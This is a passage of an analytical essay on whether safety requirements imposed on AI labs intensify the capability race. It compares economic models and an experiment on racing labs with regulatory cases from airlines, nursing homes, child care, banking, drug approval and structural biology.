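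Under the common rule, the labs would put 0.06 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50 percent, take 69 months instead of 18, and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, it could reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent. These rules maximise the labs' joint payoff, and Gan doesn't count what customers lose by waiting years for better AI.

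Most of the hurdle comes from competition for the prize. If speed no longer affected who won, the labs in Gan's model would choose a research share of 0.33 percent, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research adds, the share would be 3.1 percent and the chance 33 percent. A safety floor changes neither the competition for the prize nor how much of that danger each lab counts. It leaves N, r, k and p unchanged, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent.

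### What more safety does to the race

A floor changes V instead. As labs learn more about safety, less danger remains for a month of delay to remove, so V drops below the hurdle at the old research share. The labs then speed up until V is back at the 8.3 percent hurdle.

| Safety share imposed on every lab | Research share the labs choose | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research had stayed at 50% |
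|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 17 months | 67.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% | 46% |

The last column and the two shorter periods are estimates made with the paper's formulas, and Gan does not report them. They suggest that the labs, by speeding up, cancel roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk from both the 10 percent and 25 percent floors. The 25 percent floor would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 29 percentage points if the labs had not sped up, but it lowers it by 21.

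Gan reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the labs keep the same speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements that Gan tests, the labs' response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

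The model supports the claim that floors intensify capability competition, but not that they backfire. The offset would have to be about four times as large to cancel the gain.

Weak customer demand for safety undermines the story about Alder but not this one, because Gan's labs have no safety reputation to lose. The effect instead depends on fear of catastrophe holding labs back. OpenAI's slowing of Astra is some evidence that it does, since better safeguards would presumably have let that model go ahead sooner. But a lab whose managers dismiss the danger isn't slowing down because of it, so making development safer gives that lab no new reason to hurry.

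Economic models also differ on whether shared danger restrains labs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every player, whoever caused it. Each player expects the same harm from a catastrophe whether it races or waits, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. If that is right, labs race just as hard when the danger is small as when it is large, and a safety floor could reduce the danger without leading labs to speed up and undo some of the gain. In Gan's model, the harm does affect the choice, because a lab that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely.

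### How far to trust these numbers

The labs in Gan's model initially use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers, but they gain nothing from it because their payoff depends only on how the race ends. They can therefore move that computing power to extra safety work and extra research without lowering their payoff. With a 25 percent safety share, research stops at 75 percent only because no computing power is left. A lab that pays its staff out of this year's sales would respond much less, so the model probably overstates the offset in this respect.

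Under the same assumption, computing power used for customers is worth nothing to the lab, so the lab should move all of it into safety without being told to. Gan acknowledges this puzzle and rules out the move by fixing the safety share. The model therefore can't explain why labs would devote only 5 percent to safety, or which labs a floor would constrain.

The 75 percent starting risk is also far above most estimates. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, and repeats the main analysis with a starting risk of 25 percent. The hurdle is then only 1.7 percent a month, which is about seven times the hurdle under the common rule instead of 33 times. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 3.8 percent.

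Gan did not run the safety floors in this milder case, but the formulas can be used to estimate their effect. Refitting the model shrinks the danger and the hurdle proportionally, so the labs choose the same research shares as before. A 25 percent safety share would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 15 percent, compared with about 12 percent if the labs had not sped up. The speedup therefore offsets about a fifth of the reduction, and that fraction doesn't depend much on how dangerous one thinks AI is within this range.

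The model doesn't fit if the starting risk is below about 12 percent, because labs' impatience for profits and the small share of the danger that each one counts would then push the research share above 50 percent even without a prize. It also doesn't fit if the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed. Each lab in the model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, whereas real labs can change theirs in response to a rival.

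### One careful lab, or one fewer

In the same model, a careful lab achieves little alone, for example when one of the three adopts the very slow pace of the common rule and the other two choose their own pace in response.

| Research share of the careful lab | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
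| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down a little, and the industry gets 27 to 30 percent of the benefit of a common rule. Gan also finds that a slight slowdown by one lab makes the others slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and speed up if the prize is small.

Gan's prediction that the White House accord will not slow the race follows from the accord leaving the hurdle at 8.3 percent. The accord's audits could still reduce risk if they led labs to do more or better safety work. But the accord doesn't call for anything close to a 25 percent safety share, and the model can't measure whether audits improve safety.

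Losing a competitor can have as large an effect as a demanding floor. With two labs instead of three, Gan's research share drops from 50 to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, about the same as under the 25 percent safety share. With four or five labs, the research share rises to 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. A floor that drove out a weaker lab could therefore slow the rest. These figures depend on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't change with the number of labs.

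The number of competitors has a different effect in other models. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. All players end up equally active, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If AI development works this way, a floor should target the lab most willing to take risks, because restraining it could make the others more cautious too.

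### When speed and safety share one budget

In Gan's model, labs can spend on safety without giving up research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so each unit used for one is unavailable for the other. As the number of firms in this model grows, they shift resources from safety to speed.

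The policies they highlight include mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project. A safety floor isn't among them, but a simple example shows how one would affect a budget split between speed and safety. Suppose each firm has 100 units and spends 90 on speed and 10 on safety. A law requiring at least 25 units for safety leaves 75 for speed, a cut of one sixth. No firm falls behind the others, because all of them slow down equally. Risk falls both because firms do more safety work and because they move more slowly. The offset is negative, since the slowdown adds to the safety gain.

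A careful firm that already spent 30 units on safety would not have to change anything. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, reports that when one firm in the model credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. A law that forces the careless firms to do this is about as credible as a commitment can be. By that logic, the careful firm would slow down further because it has less reason to fear that a rival will get there first. Under the claim about displaced rivalry, it would instead speed up.

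Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may support common rules partly because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace. This gives a self-interested lab a reason to lobby for a floor besides hoping to burden its rivals.

All this assumes a fixed budget. A firm that wanted to keep spending 90 units on speed while spending 25 on safety could raise the extra 15 from investors. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always make advanced AI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because some of the money goes into safety. Above a critical number of firms, that effect reverses. Firms in such a crowded race also keep going even when they expect success to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

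### Whether better safety makes waiting worthwhile

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than capabilities do at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk tends to grow as the firm moves further above it.

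The firms may race forever, or they may settle into what the paper calls pacing. A leader that paces advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. The follower races until it draws level. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are already so far above the threshold that waiting no longer seems worth it.

Racing is the only stable pattern when the danger of running ahead is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At levels in between, both are stable, so two identical pairs of firms could behave in opposite ways depending on what each firm expects its rival to do.

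Faster progress in safety favours pacing, where firms advance no faster than safety does. Suppose two firms would each increase profits by 10 percent a year at full speed, and safety moves at half that speed. Pacing would reduce their profit growth to 5 percent, so the pair does better by pacing if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5 percent a year. If safety moved at 80 percent of full speed, pacing would reduce growth by only 2 points, and a risk of 2 percent a year would justify it. Either firm may still be tempted to run ahead alone, but both have less to gain from racing when safety moves faster.

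This seems to contradict Gan's model, in which labs race harder when safety research improves. The results differ because safety work in Gan's model only ever removes a fraction of the danger, so waiting has diminishing benefits, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that waiting long enough removes the danger completely.

Their model takes the speed of safety progress as given and doesn't include a safety floor, but its results suggest that two floors of equal cost could have opposite effects. A floor that requires funding for research on making advanced models trustworthy would raise the threshold faster, which favours restraint. One that requires emergency shutdown systems might only make exceeding the threshold less deadly, which favours racing.

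Secrecy also increases the gain from breaking an informal truce, because a firm that can hide a new capability until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a longer delay between building and releasing a model makes pacing harder to sustain. A compulsory test before release could lengthen that delay and so make pacing harder, unless the law also required that rivals or the public be told what the lab had built.

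### Rushing to release

A lab can also compete by releasing a finished model too early. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each choose whether to release now or test first. In their model, a firm that releases before its rival keeps more than half of the market later, because users find it hard to switch and their data improves the product.

A numerical example shows when this leads to a race to the bottom. One unit is the profit a safe system earns in one period. Each firm's system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case releasing it would cost the firm 1 unit in liability. Releasing it untested therefore loses 0.1 units on average (0.45 − 0.55). Testing would catch every unsafe system, and the two firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

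| Market share a lone early firm keeps | Expected gain from being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.135 | Both release untested |
| 70% | 0.09 | Both release or both test, depending on what each expects |
| 60% | 0.045 | Both test |

In the top row, the gain from being first exceeds the expected loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. The middle row shows what the paper calls fear of missing out. A firm would rather test if its rival tests. But if the rival releases early, doing the same looks better than testing, because the two firms then share the early market and each expects to lose only 0.05.

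A law requiring the test would stop the rush in both cases. It would also raise each firm's expected earnings from 0.175, when neither tests, to 0.225, when both do. The case for a floor is clearest here, because the firms, like the regulator, prefer that both test but can't bring that about on their own.

The incentive to be first is stronger when the firms use similar technology. If the two systems' flaws were unrelated, the gain from being first shown in the top row would fall from 0.135 to about 0.06, because there would be fewer cases where both firms have a safe product and compete. Leading AI labs use similar methods, so 0.135 may be closer to their situation.

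However, when tests are unreliable and the risk is fairly high, firms in this model may delay their own releases to learn from each other's. There is then no rush for a compulsory test to prevent, and the test can block a release that both firms would have learned from.

Choi and colleagues also consider liability, which makes moving fast more expensive rather than less dangerous. They put the right liability at D/(1 + C), where D is the harm an unsafe system does to society and C is the benefit a safe one brings consumers, both measured as multiples of the firm's profit. With a harm of 10 and a consumer benefit of 4, the firm should pay 2. Making it pay for all the harm would leave it too cautious, because it earns only a fifth of the total benefit. In the example with an 80 percent share, raising liability from 1 to 1.5 would be enough to make both firms test.

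But liability doesn't remove the advantage of being first, so the economists still see a role for direct regulation where that advantage or the fear of missing out remains strong.

The form of such regulation may matter a lot. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares a level of quality that firms must reach before release with a fixed waiting period. A well-chosen quality standard produces the best timing for society, but a waiting period makes things worse. Suppose that rivalry would lead two firms to release after 12 months of work, and a law adds a three-month wait after a firm declares its model finished. The firms declare after 9 months and still release at 12, so the public gets a model with three months' less work in it.

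This result assumes that work on a model stops once the wait begins and that a better model is a safer one. The second assumption is reasonable for reliability but not for help with biological weapons, where a more capable model can do more harm. Still, the result shows a weakness in the four-month test that Alder, Birch and Cedar face. The labs have to make a model good enough to pass if it can fail the test, but if the test merely takes four months, Birch can start it with a less finished model.

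Neither of these models lets a firm choose how much to invest in capability, so they can show that a floor stops a hasty release, but not whether firms then put the effort into building the next AI system sooner.

### What people do when they fall behind

Economic models assume that labs calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* shows how people behave in a similar situation. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 online participants, each playing a company racing against one other company.

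In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The more often they had chosen Unsafe, the higher this risk was, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

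Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people who disliked risk would choose it less. The data supported neither prediction. People in every group chose Unsafe often, even when the maximum was 90 percent.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, one Unsafe choice was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe. When the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent, that one choice carried only a 10 percent risk. Because a little corner-cutting could win the whole prize, labs also fear it in their rivals.

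The clearest pattern in the data was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This result held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last move.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048). In the other version, which left out the player's first move, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead, if anything, made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so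 a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

If imitation drives unsafe choices, a floor should reduce them by more than its direct effect, because stopping Birch from cutting corners would also remove Cedar's reason to copy it. But the experiment had no floor and gave players no other way to get ahead, so it can't show whether people who have lost the Unsafe option would look for other ways to move faster. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike a catastrophe that harms everyone.

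### Where the resources for safety come from

The models differ on whether a floor speeds up development, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about where the extra safety work comes from. We can show this within a single model using Gan's formulas. The table compares ways of raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent.

| Source of the extra 20 points | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
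|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Customers, and labs then race harder | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Customers, with research unchanged | 50% | 18 months | 46% |
| Capability research | 30% | 21 months | 36% |

Gan reports the research shares and risks in the first two rows, and the last two rows are further estimates from the same formulas. Development stays as fast as before or gets faster if the computing power for safety comes from customers, but slows by about three months if it comes from research. All three versions of the floor make a catastrophe less likely than no floor, but the version in the last row removes almost twice as much risk as the one in the second.

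In Gan's model, a floor speeds up a moderate race but slows down an extreme one, because labs in an extreme race have no computing power left to take from customers. With four labs, competition is so intense that each already puts 95 percent of its computing power into research and 5 percent into safety. Raising the safety share to 25 percent therefore cuts research to 75 percent. The race then takes about 16 months instead of 14.6, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 81 to about 54 percent.

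Real labs lie somewhere between these cases. A lab that depends on subscriptions can't cut its service much without losing the income that pays for its chips, so it would have to divert some resources from research to safety work. A lab with patient investors can let its service suffer for a while, so the floor would hardly delay its next model.

A lab can also buy more chips. To raise its safety share to 25 percent without cutting research or service, it would need about 27 percent more computing power. If its computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it will gain that much in about two months.

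## What happened in other industries when one kind of rivalry was restricted

Regulators in many industries have restricted one way of competing, and economists have studied how firms responded. Rivalry shifted to other forms most clearly among American airlines, whose fares the government controlled for forty years. Rules that set a minimum level of care or safety usually had different effects, with firms spending less on things the rule didn't cover and some leaving the market.

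### Fixed fares and half-empty planes

From 1938 to 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes between states and what they could charge. Airlines could still choose how many flights to run and what service to offer on board.

An example shows why this led to too many flights. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $5,000 to run however full it is, and 1,000 people a day want to fly the route. At a fixed fare of $100, any flight with more than 50 passengers makes a profit. Because airlines can't cut fares, they compete for passengers by offering more convenient departure times, and they add flights until there are 20 a day and the average plane is half full. If the Board raises the fare to $125 to help the airlines, and the same people still fly, the airlines spend the extra revenue on more flights until there are 25 a day and planes are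 40 percent full.

The real figures fit this pattern. The main domestic airlines filled about 60 percent of their seats at the start of the 1960s and slightly less than half in 1971. Fixed fares weren't the only cause of the decline, because airlines were also taking delivery of much larger planes during a recession. But George Douglas and James Miller, the economists who studied this rivalry most closely before deregulation, concluded that it had lasting effects on the industry. *The Allocation of Aircraft Between Markets Under Regulation and Deregulation* (Brown, 1989) summarises their finding that competition in flight frequency led airlines to buy more aircraft, especially smaller ones, than they would have needed without regulation.

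Economists couldn't observe a national market without fare control, so they estimated what fares would have been. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that regulation had let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas offered a comparison because they were outside the Board's control, and they charged much less. Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, also estimated that unregulated fares would have been lower. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed Keeler's study and reported that he attributed the higher fares to too little competition on price and too much on service, mainly through frequent flights.

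The Board made the problem worse when it based fares on the airlines' actual costs. Emptier planes raised the cost per passenger, which justified higher fares, which paid for more flights. In the early 1970s the Board tried to break this cycle by calculating fares as if airlines filled 55 percent of their seats. In the example above, that would set the fare at about $91, and an airline with emptier planes would have to absorb the loss. Douglas and Miller (1974), in *The CAB's Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation*, thought the new approach might prove "enlightened" but doubted it would last. They had testified in the investigation as experts for the Department of Transportation.

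Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, described nearly overwhelming evidence that fare control promoted inefficiency and made fares much higher than necessary. Congress ended the control of fares and routes in 1978. American airlines now fill more than 80% of their seats.

This episode supports the last step in the argument from Alder's side, that rivalry restricted in one area moves to another. But airlines also had a uniform safety floor throughout this period, because every carrier had to meet federal rules on aircraft, maintenance and crews. Those rules stayed in force after 1978, and accident rates kept falling. If the safety floor had caused airlines to run half-empty planes, they should have kept running them after fare control ended.

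### Agreements to fly less

Before Congress abolished fare control, the Board tried to directly restrict the competition that had shifted from fares to the number of flights. In 1971 it let American, TWA and United agree to cut flights on a few busy long-distance routes. It allowed similar agreements on more routes during the fuel shortage that began in 1973.

In the example, cutting 20 flights a day to 15 would fill two thirds of the seats and save the airlines $25,000 a day. Passengers would still pay $100, have fewer departures to choose from and sit in fuller planes. The agreements stopped wasteful competition over the number of flights, but because fares were still fixed, the airlines kept the savings. The agreements covered only certain routes, so an airline could move its spare planes to other routes and compete harder there.

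The Justice Department opposed the agreements because they restricted competition, and the Board withdrew its approval in 1975. The fuel shortage had eased by then, and many politicians had come to think the Board protected airlines from competition at passengers' expense.

A competition authority would see an agreement among AI labs to slow down as similar to the airlines' agreement, because the labs would be limiting what they offered customers and saving themselves money. But the labs would have a better justification than the airlines had, since a race to build dangerous AI could harm people who never use it, whereas empty seats mostly wasted money and fuel. The agreement would need to cover every important route to more capable AI. If it limited only the size of training runs, for example, labs could still race to develop better algorithms.

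### Staffing rules and the staff they left out

Many American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident each day. These rules resemble a safety floor much more than fare control does, because they apply to every home and allow any home to provide more. Homes can still decide how many cleaners, cooks and activity organisers to employ, and often which kinds of nurses to hire.

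Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, tracked individual homes as California and Ohio changed their staffing rules. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5 percent on average. But the rules counted an hour from an aide the same as an hour from a trained nurse, so homes shifted towards aides. They also cut staff who don't provide direct care. Even so, inspectors cited homes for fewer severe failings, and some health conditions that need intensive nursing improved.

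National data show the same kind of saving. *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution* (Bowblis and Hyer, 2013) compared homes' staffing from 1999 to 2004 with their states' rules. When states raised their requirements for nurses and other direct-care staff, homes employed fewer people in housekeeping, food service and activities.

It is less clear whether residents benefited. Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, compared nursing homes far below a new staffing minimum, which had to hire many more people, with homes just below it. If extra staff improve care, quality should have risen most in the homes that hired most. Homes increased aides' hours by 10 percent on average, and some by up to 30 percent, but Matsudaira found no effect on patients' outcomes or overall quality. Cuts elsewhere may have cancelled some of the benefit, or additional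 aides may help less than additional nurses.

In 2018 California raised its minimum for nursing homes from 3.2 to 3.5 nursing hours per resident a day and added a minimum of 2.4 hours from aides. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared California's homes with those in neighbouring states that kept their rules. Total nursing time rose by 0.184 hours, or about 11 minutes a day, with roughly nine of those minutes from aides. Only about 70 percent of homes met the new minimum for aides, and 90 percent met the total.

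Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute that Rachel Werner directs, reports that staffing rules raised staffing in nursing homes without causing the closures that homes had long warned of. The finding comes from a March 2026 study by Werner and colleagues of nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years. Homes spent about $273,000 more a year on labour, while their net patient revenue rose by about $546,000. Werner called the extra revenue a bit of a mystery and suggested that states may have raised their payments, or that homes may have taken more patients with better-paying insurance. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, points out that the study didn't examine whether homes saved money by cutting other departments, such as housekeeping.

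Hospitals had fewer ways to substitute one input for another. A 1999 California law set a minimum number of nurses per patient for each kind of hospital unit. *How do hospitals respond to input regulation* (Raja, 2023) compares general wards that had been below the new minimum with those already above it. The understaffed wards added 58 minutes of nursing time per patient per day, and their wage bill per patient day rose by 9 percent. Raja found little reduction in other staff or equipment, which is consistent with California's strict rules on which tasks each profession may perform, because those rules make it hard to replace a doctor or an aide with a nurse.

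The hospitals also adapted by hiring more nurses with lower qualifications and more who were young or newly licensed. They cut their capacity by 16 beds, or 14 percent, and kept the remaining beds fuller. Heart attack patients went home about 5 percent sooner and were no more likely to return within 30 days, which suggests that their care had improved. Their death rate in hospital didn't change. The improvement took time to appear. Stays were 2.6 percent shorter within a year, which could have been chance, and 6.9 percent shorter after three years. Earlier studies that covered a shorter period had found mixed effects or none.

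These cases suggest that a floor on AI safety could displace other safety work. If a law required extensive tests for help with biological weapons, a lab might reassign researchers who had been studying whether its models deceive people. Total safety effort would then rise by less than the law required, and some dangers would get less attention than before. A floor measured in hours of testing or computing power would also give labs an incentive to meet it with cheap automated tests, much as nursing homes met their staffing floors with aides.

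The resemblance to AI development is weaker on speed, because a nursing home doesn't gain a lasting advantage by developing a better kind of care a month before its neighbour. These studies therefore can't show whether a rule would make firms race harder to innovate, but they do show that firms look for savings in activities close to the one the rule makes more expensive.

### Child care centres that improved and centres that left

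American states also set minimum standards for child care, such as the number of staff per child and staff training. Centres can still set their own prices and offer better care than the law requires. Parents can compare some features before they enrol a child, but they can't watch what happens all day.

In Ronnen's model, a quality floor leads the better firm to raise its quality too. Chipty and Witte (1997) tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, using data on individual child care centres in a nationally representative sample of markets. Where standards didn't drive centres out, both the average and the highest quality in a market could rise. Chipty and Witte presume that the better centres were trying to distinguish themselves from improved rivals and avoid a price war.

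But standards also made firms more likely to leave some markets. When very high standards drove out high-quality firms, both average and maximum quality fell. A demanding standard can drive out a good firm because a centre can provide good care overall and still fall short on a specific legal requirement.

Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found a similar trade-off in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, published in 2011. They followed child care centres and local markets over time, which helped them separate the effect of the rules from lasting differences between states. Allowing one fewer infant per member of staff reduced the number of centres by roughly a tenth. Regulation reduced the number of centres most in poorer areas and improved quality, judged partly by whether centres had earned professional accreditation, most in richer ones.

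Even when good firms stay in the market, their customers may not get lower prices. Panzar and Savage (2011) show in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality* that when some firms cheat on a reputation for quality, a higher minimum standard can raise or lower the price of the best products.

In child care, as in AI, customers can't see much of the quality they are paying for. But child care has many small firms, so a local market may lose one centre without much effect on the rest. Losing one leading AI lab could change the whole race, as it does in Gan's model. No current AI law is expensive enough to make a leading lab close, but a law could deter a newcomer. The child care evidence also suggests checking whether a demanding rule would unexpectedly burden a careful lab, for example by requiring a specific test when the lab has developed a better one.

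### Capital floors and a cap on deposit rates

Bank regulation allows a direct comparison between a safety floor and a limit on rivalry. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that the owners lose something if loans go bad. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, a 2000 paper by Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that capital requirements can make banks careful but are a wasteful way to do so when used alone. The paper uses a mathematical model, so it explains how the rules could work but does not measure their actual effects.

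In the model, banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates, which reduces their future profits and leaves them with less to lose if they fail. Requiring more capital encourages caution because owners lose more of their own money if a gamble fails. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits, which encourages gambling. A ceiling on deposit rates protects those profits.

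Invented figures can illustrate the model. A bank holds 100 in insured deposits. Safe loans earn 10 percent. A gamble earns 20 percent four times out of five and otherwise loses half the money, so it earns 6 percent on average. If the gamble fails, the bank closes and its owners lose all future profits, but the deposit insurer covers the depositors' losses. Owners expect a 12 percent return on their capital and discount future profits at the same rate. The last two columns show what each strategy is worth to the owners after subtracting that return on their capital.

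| Deposit rate | Capital per 100 of deposits | Value of lending safely | Value of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0 | 28 | 36 |
| 7% | 5 | 27 | 34 |
| 7% | 22.5 | 24 | 24 |
| 6% | 0 | 37 | 39 |
| 6% | 5 | 36 | 36 |

When competition pushes the deposit rate to 7 percent, a capital floor of 5 isn't enough to stop the bank from preferring to gamble. The floor would have to be 22.5 for safe lending to pay as well. A 6 percent ceiling on the deposit rate isn't quite enough without capital either. Combining the ceiling with a floor of 5 is enough, and it leaves owners with 36 instead of 24, but depositors receive less interest.

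A ceiling on one kind of competition works best when firms can't compete in other ways. The United States capped deposit rates from the 1930s until the 1980s, so banks competed by offering free services, convenient branches and gifts such as toasters, much as airlines had offered extra flights. When market interest rates rose in the 1970s, many savers moved their money to funds that the ceilings didn't cover.

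For AI, the capital requirement corresponds to a safety floor, and the ceiling on deposit rates to a pace limit. The parallel supports Gan's finding that a common limit on research reduces risk much further when combined with a safety floor. But capability gains are much harder to define and observe than deposit rates, which banks advertise. Banks in the model also gamble partly because insurance protects their depositors from the losses. AI labs have no such insurer, although the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

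### Drug approval and the pressure to finish

Of these industries, drug development has the rule most like Alder, Birch and Cedar's four-month test. Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Every company has to convince the same agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies can still compete on which diseases they study, how quickly they finish trials and who reaches the market first.

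Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* compared the number of new drugs introduced before and after the 1962 law set a stricter floor. Companies introduced more than 40 a year between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. The law can't explain the whole decline, because new drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had not passed the same law. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that a common standard companies must meet before selling anything generally speeds up an industry. Many patients probably lost useful medicines or had to wait longer for them.

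The stricter standard also moved some of the pressure for speed onto the regulator. Companies and patients complained about slow reviews, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target times for its decisions, initially 6 months for urgent applications and 12 for most others.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA drug approvals bunched in the weeks just before a review deadline (*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and about four times the odds of later receiving a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning label.

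Few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than these figures suggest. FDA staff also disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. In a larger analysis in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. These drugs might be unusual in other ways, since reviewers may take longest over the most difficult cases. But drugs approved soon after a deadline, which presumably included difficult cases too, didn't show the same problems.

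This means that the approval standard's effect depends on whether the people applying it have enough time, not that the standard failed. If an AI law gave a government office eight weeks to object to a model and treated silence as consent, an understaffed office might rush its review and approve a dangerous model in the last few days, even if the lab had cut no corners.

A patent and a period of legal exclusivity also protect the first drug company's product, and doctors can rely on the regulator's approval. AI labs mostly lack these advantages. A lab that passes a compulsory test may see a rival match its model within months, so it has a stronger reason than a drug company to begin its next product at once.

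### Scientists racing to publish

Unlike these cases, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's study of structural biology directly measures how much racing lowers quality. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams often pursue the same protein, and the team that publishes first gets most of the credit.

Structural biology is unusually well suited to research on racing because scientists deposit each finished structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, along with dates and standard measures of its precision and its fit to the experimental data. No law sets a minimum quality for these structures. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to estimate how important its structure was likely to be. This let them compare projects that promised a lot of credit with projects that promised little.

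Scientists faced more competition on the more promising projects, finished them faster, and produced lower-quality structures. To test whether promising proteins might simply be harder to study, Hill and Stein compared university teams with researchers at large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Quality dropped much less at the consortia on the most promising proteins. If difficulty had been the main explanation, both groups should have struggled.

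This is good evidence for the opposing claim's basic assumption, that people give up quality for speed when much depends on being first. It also suggests that disclosure may not stop a rush, since scientists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of a protein structure. An AI lab's safety is much harder to measure than the quality of a protein structure, so publishing information about it may do even less.

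*Scooped!*, a companion study by Hill and Stein, found that teams that lost these races were only about 2.5 percent less likely to publish and received about 20 percent fewer citations. The losers still got around 45 percent of the total citations to both teams' papers. Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, who expected losing to be considerably worse. People can therefore race harder than the prize justifies. If AI labs also overestimate how much they lose by coming second, better evidence about what happens to runners-up could slow them down without any rule.

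Scientists who rush to determine a structure mostly harm the quality of research, and another team can correct the structure later, whereas a careless AI release may not be reversible. But AI labs and structural biologists share a problem that nursing homes don't have. Their most important projects attract the most rivals, so people are most likely to rush those projects.

### Price controls and safety floors

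| Case | What the rule fixed | What stayed free | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1938–1978 | Fares and routes | Flights and service | More flights and emptier planes |
| Airline agreements, 1971–1975 | Number of flights on some routes | Other routes | Fewer flights, with fares still fixed |
| Nursing homes | Minimum nursing hours | Other staff, often the type of nurse | More nursing, fewer support staff |
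| California hospitals | Minimum nurses per patient | Number of beds, nurses' experience | More nursing, fewer beds, shorter stays |
| Child care | Minimum staffing and training | Price, extra quality | Better care in some places, fewer centres |
| Banks (model only) | Minimum capital | Deposit rates, unless capped | A low floor fails alone but works with a cap |
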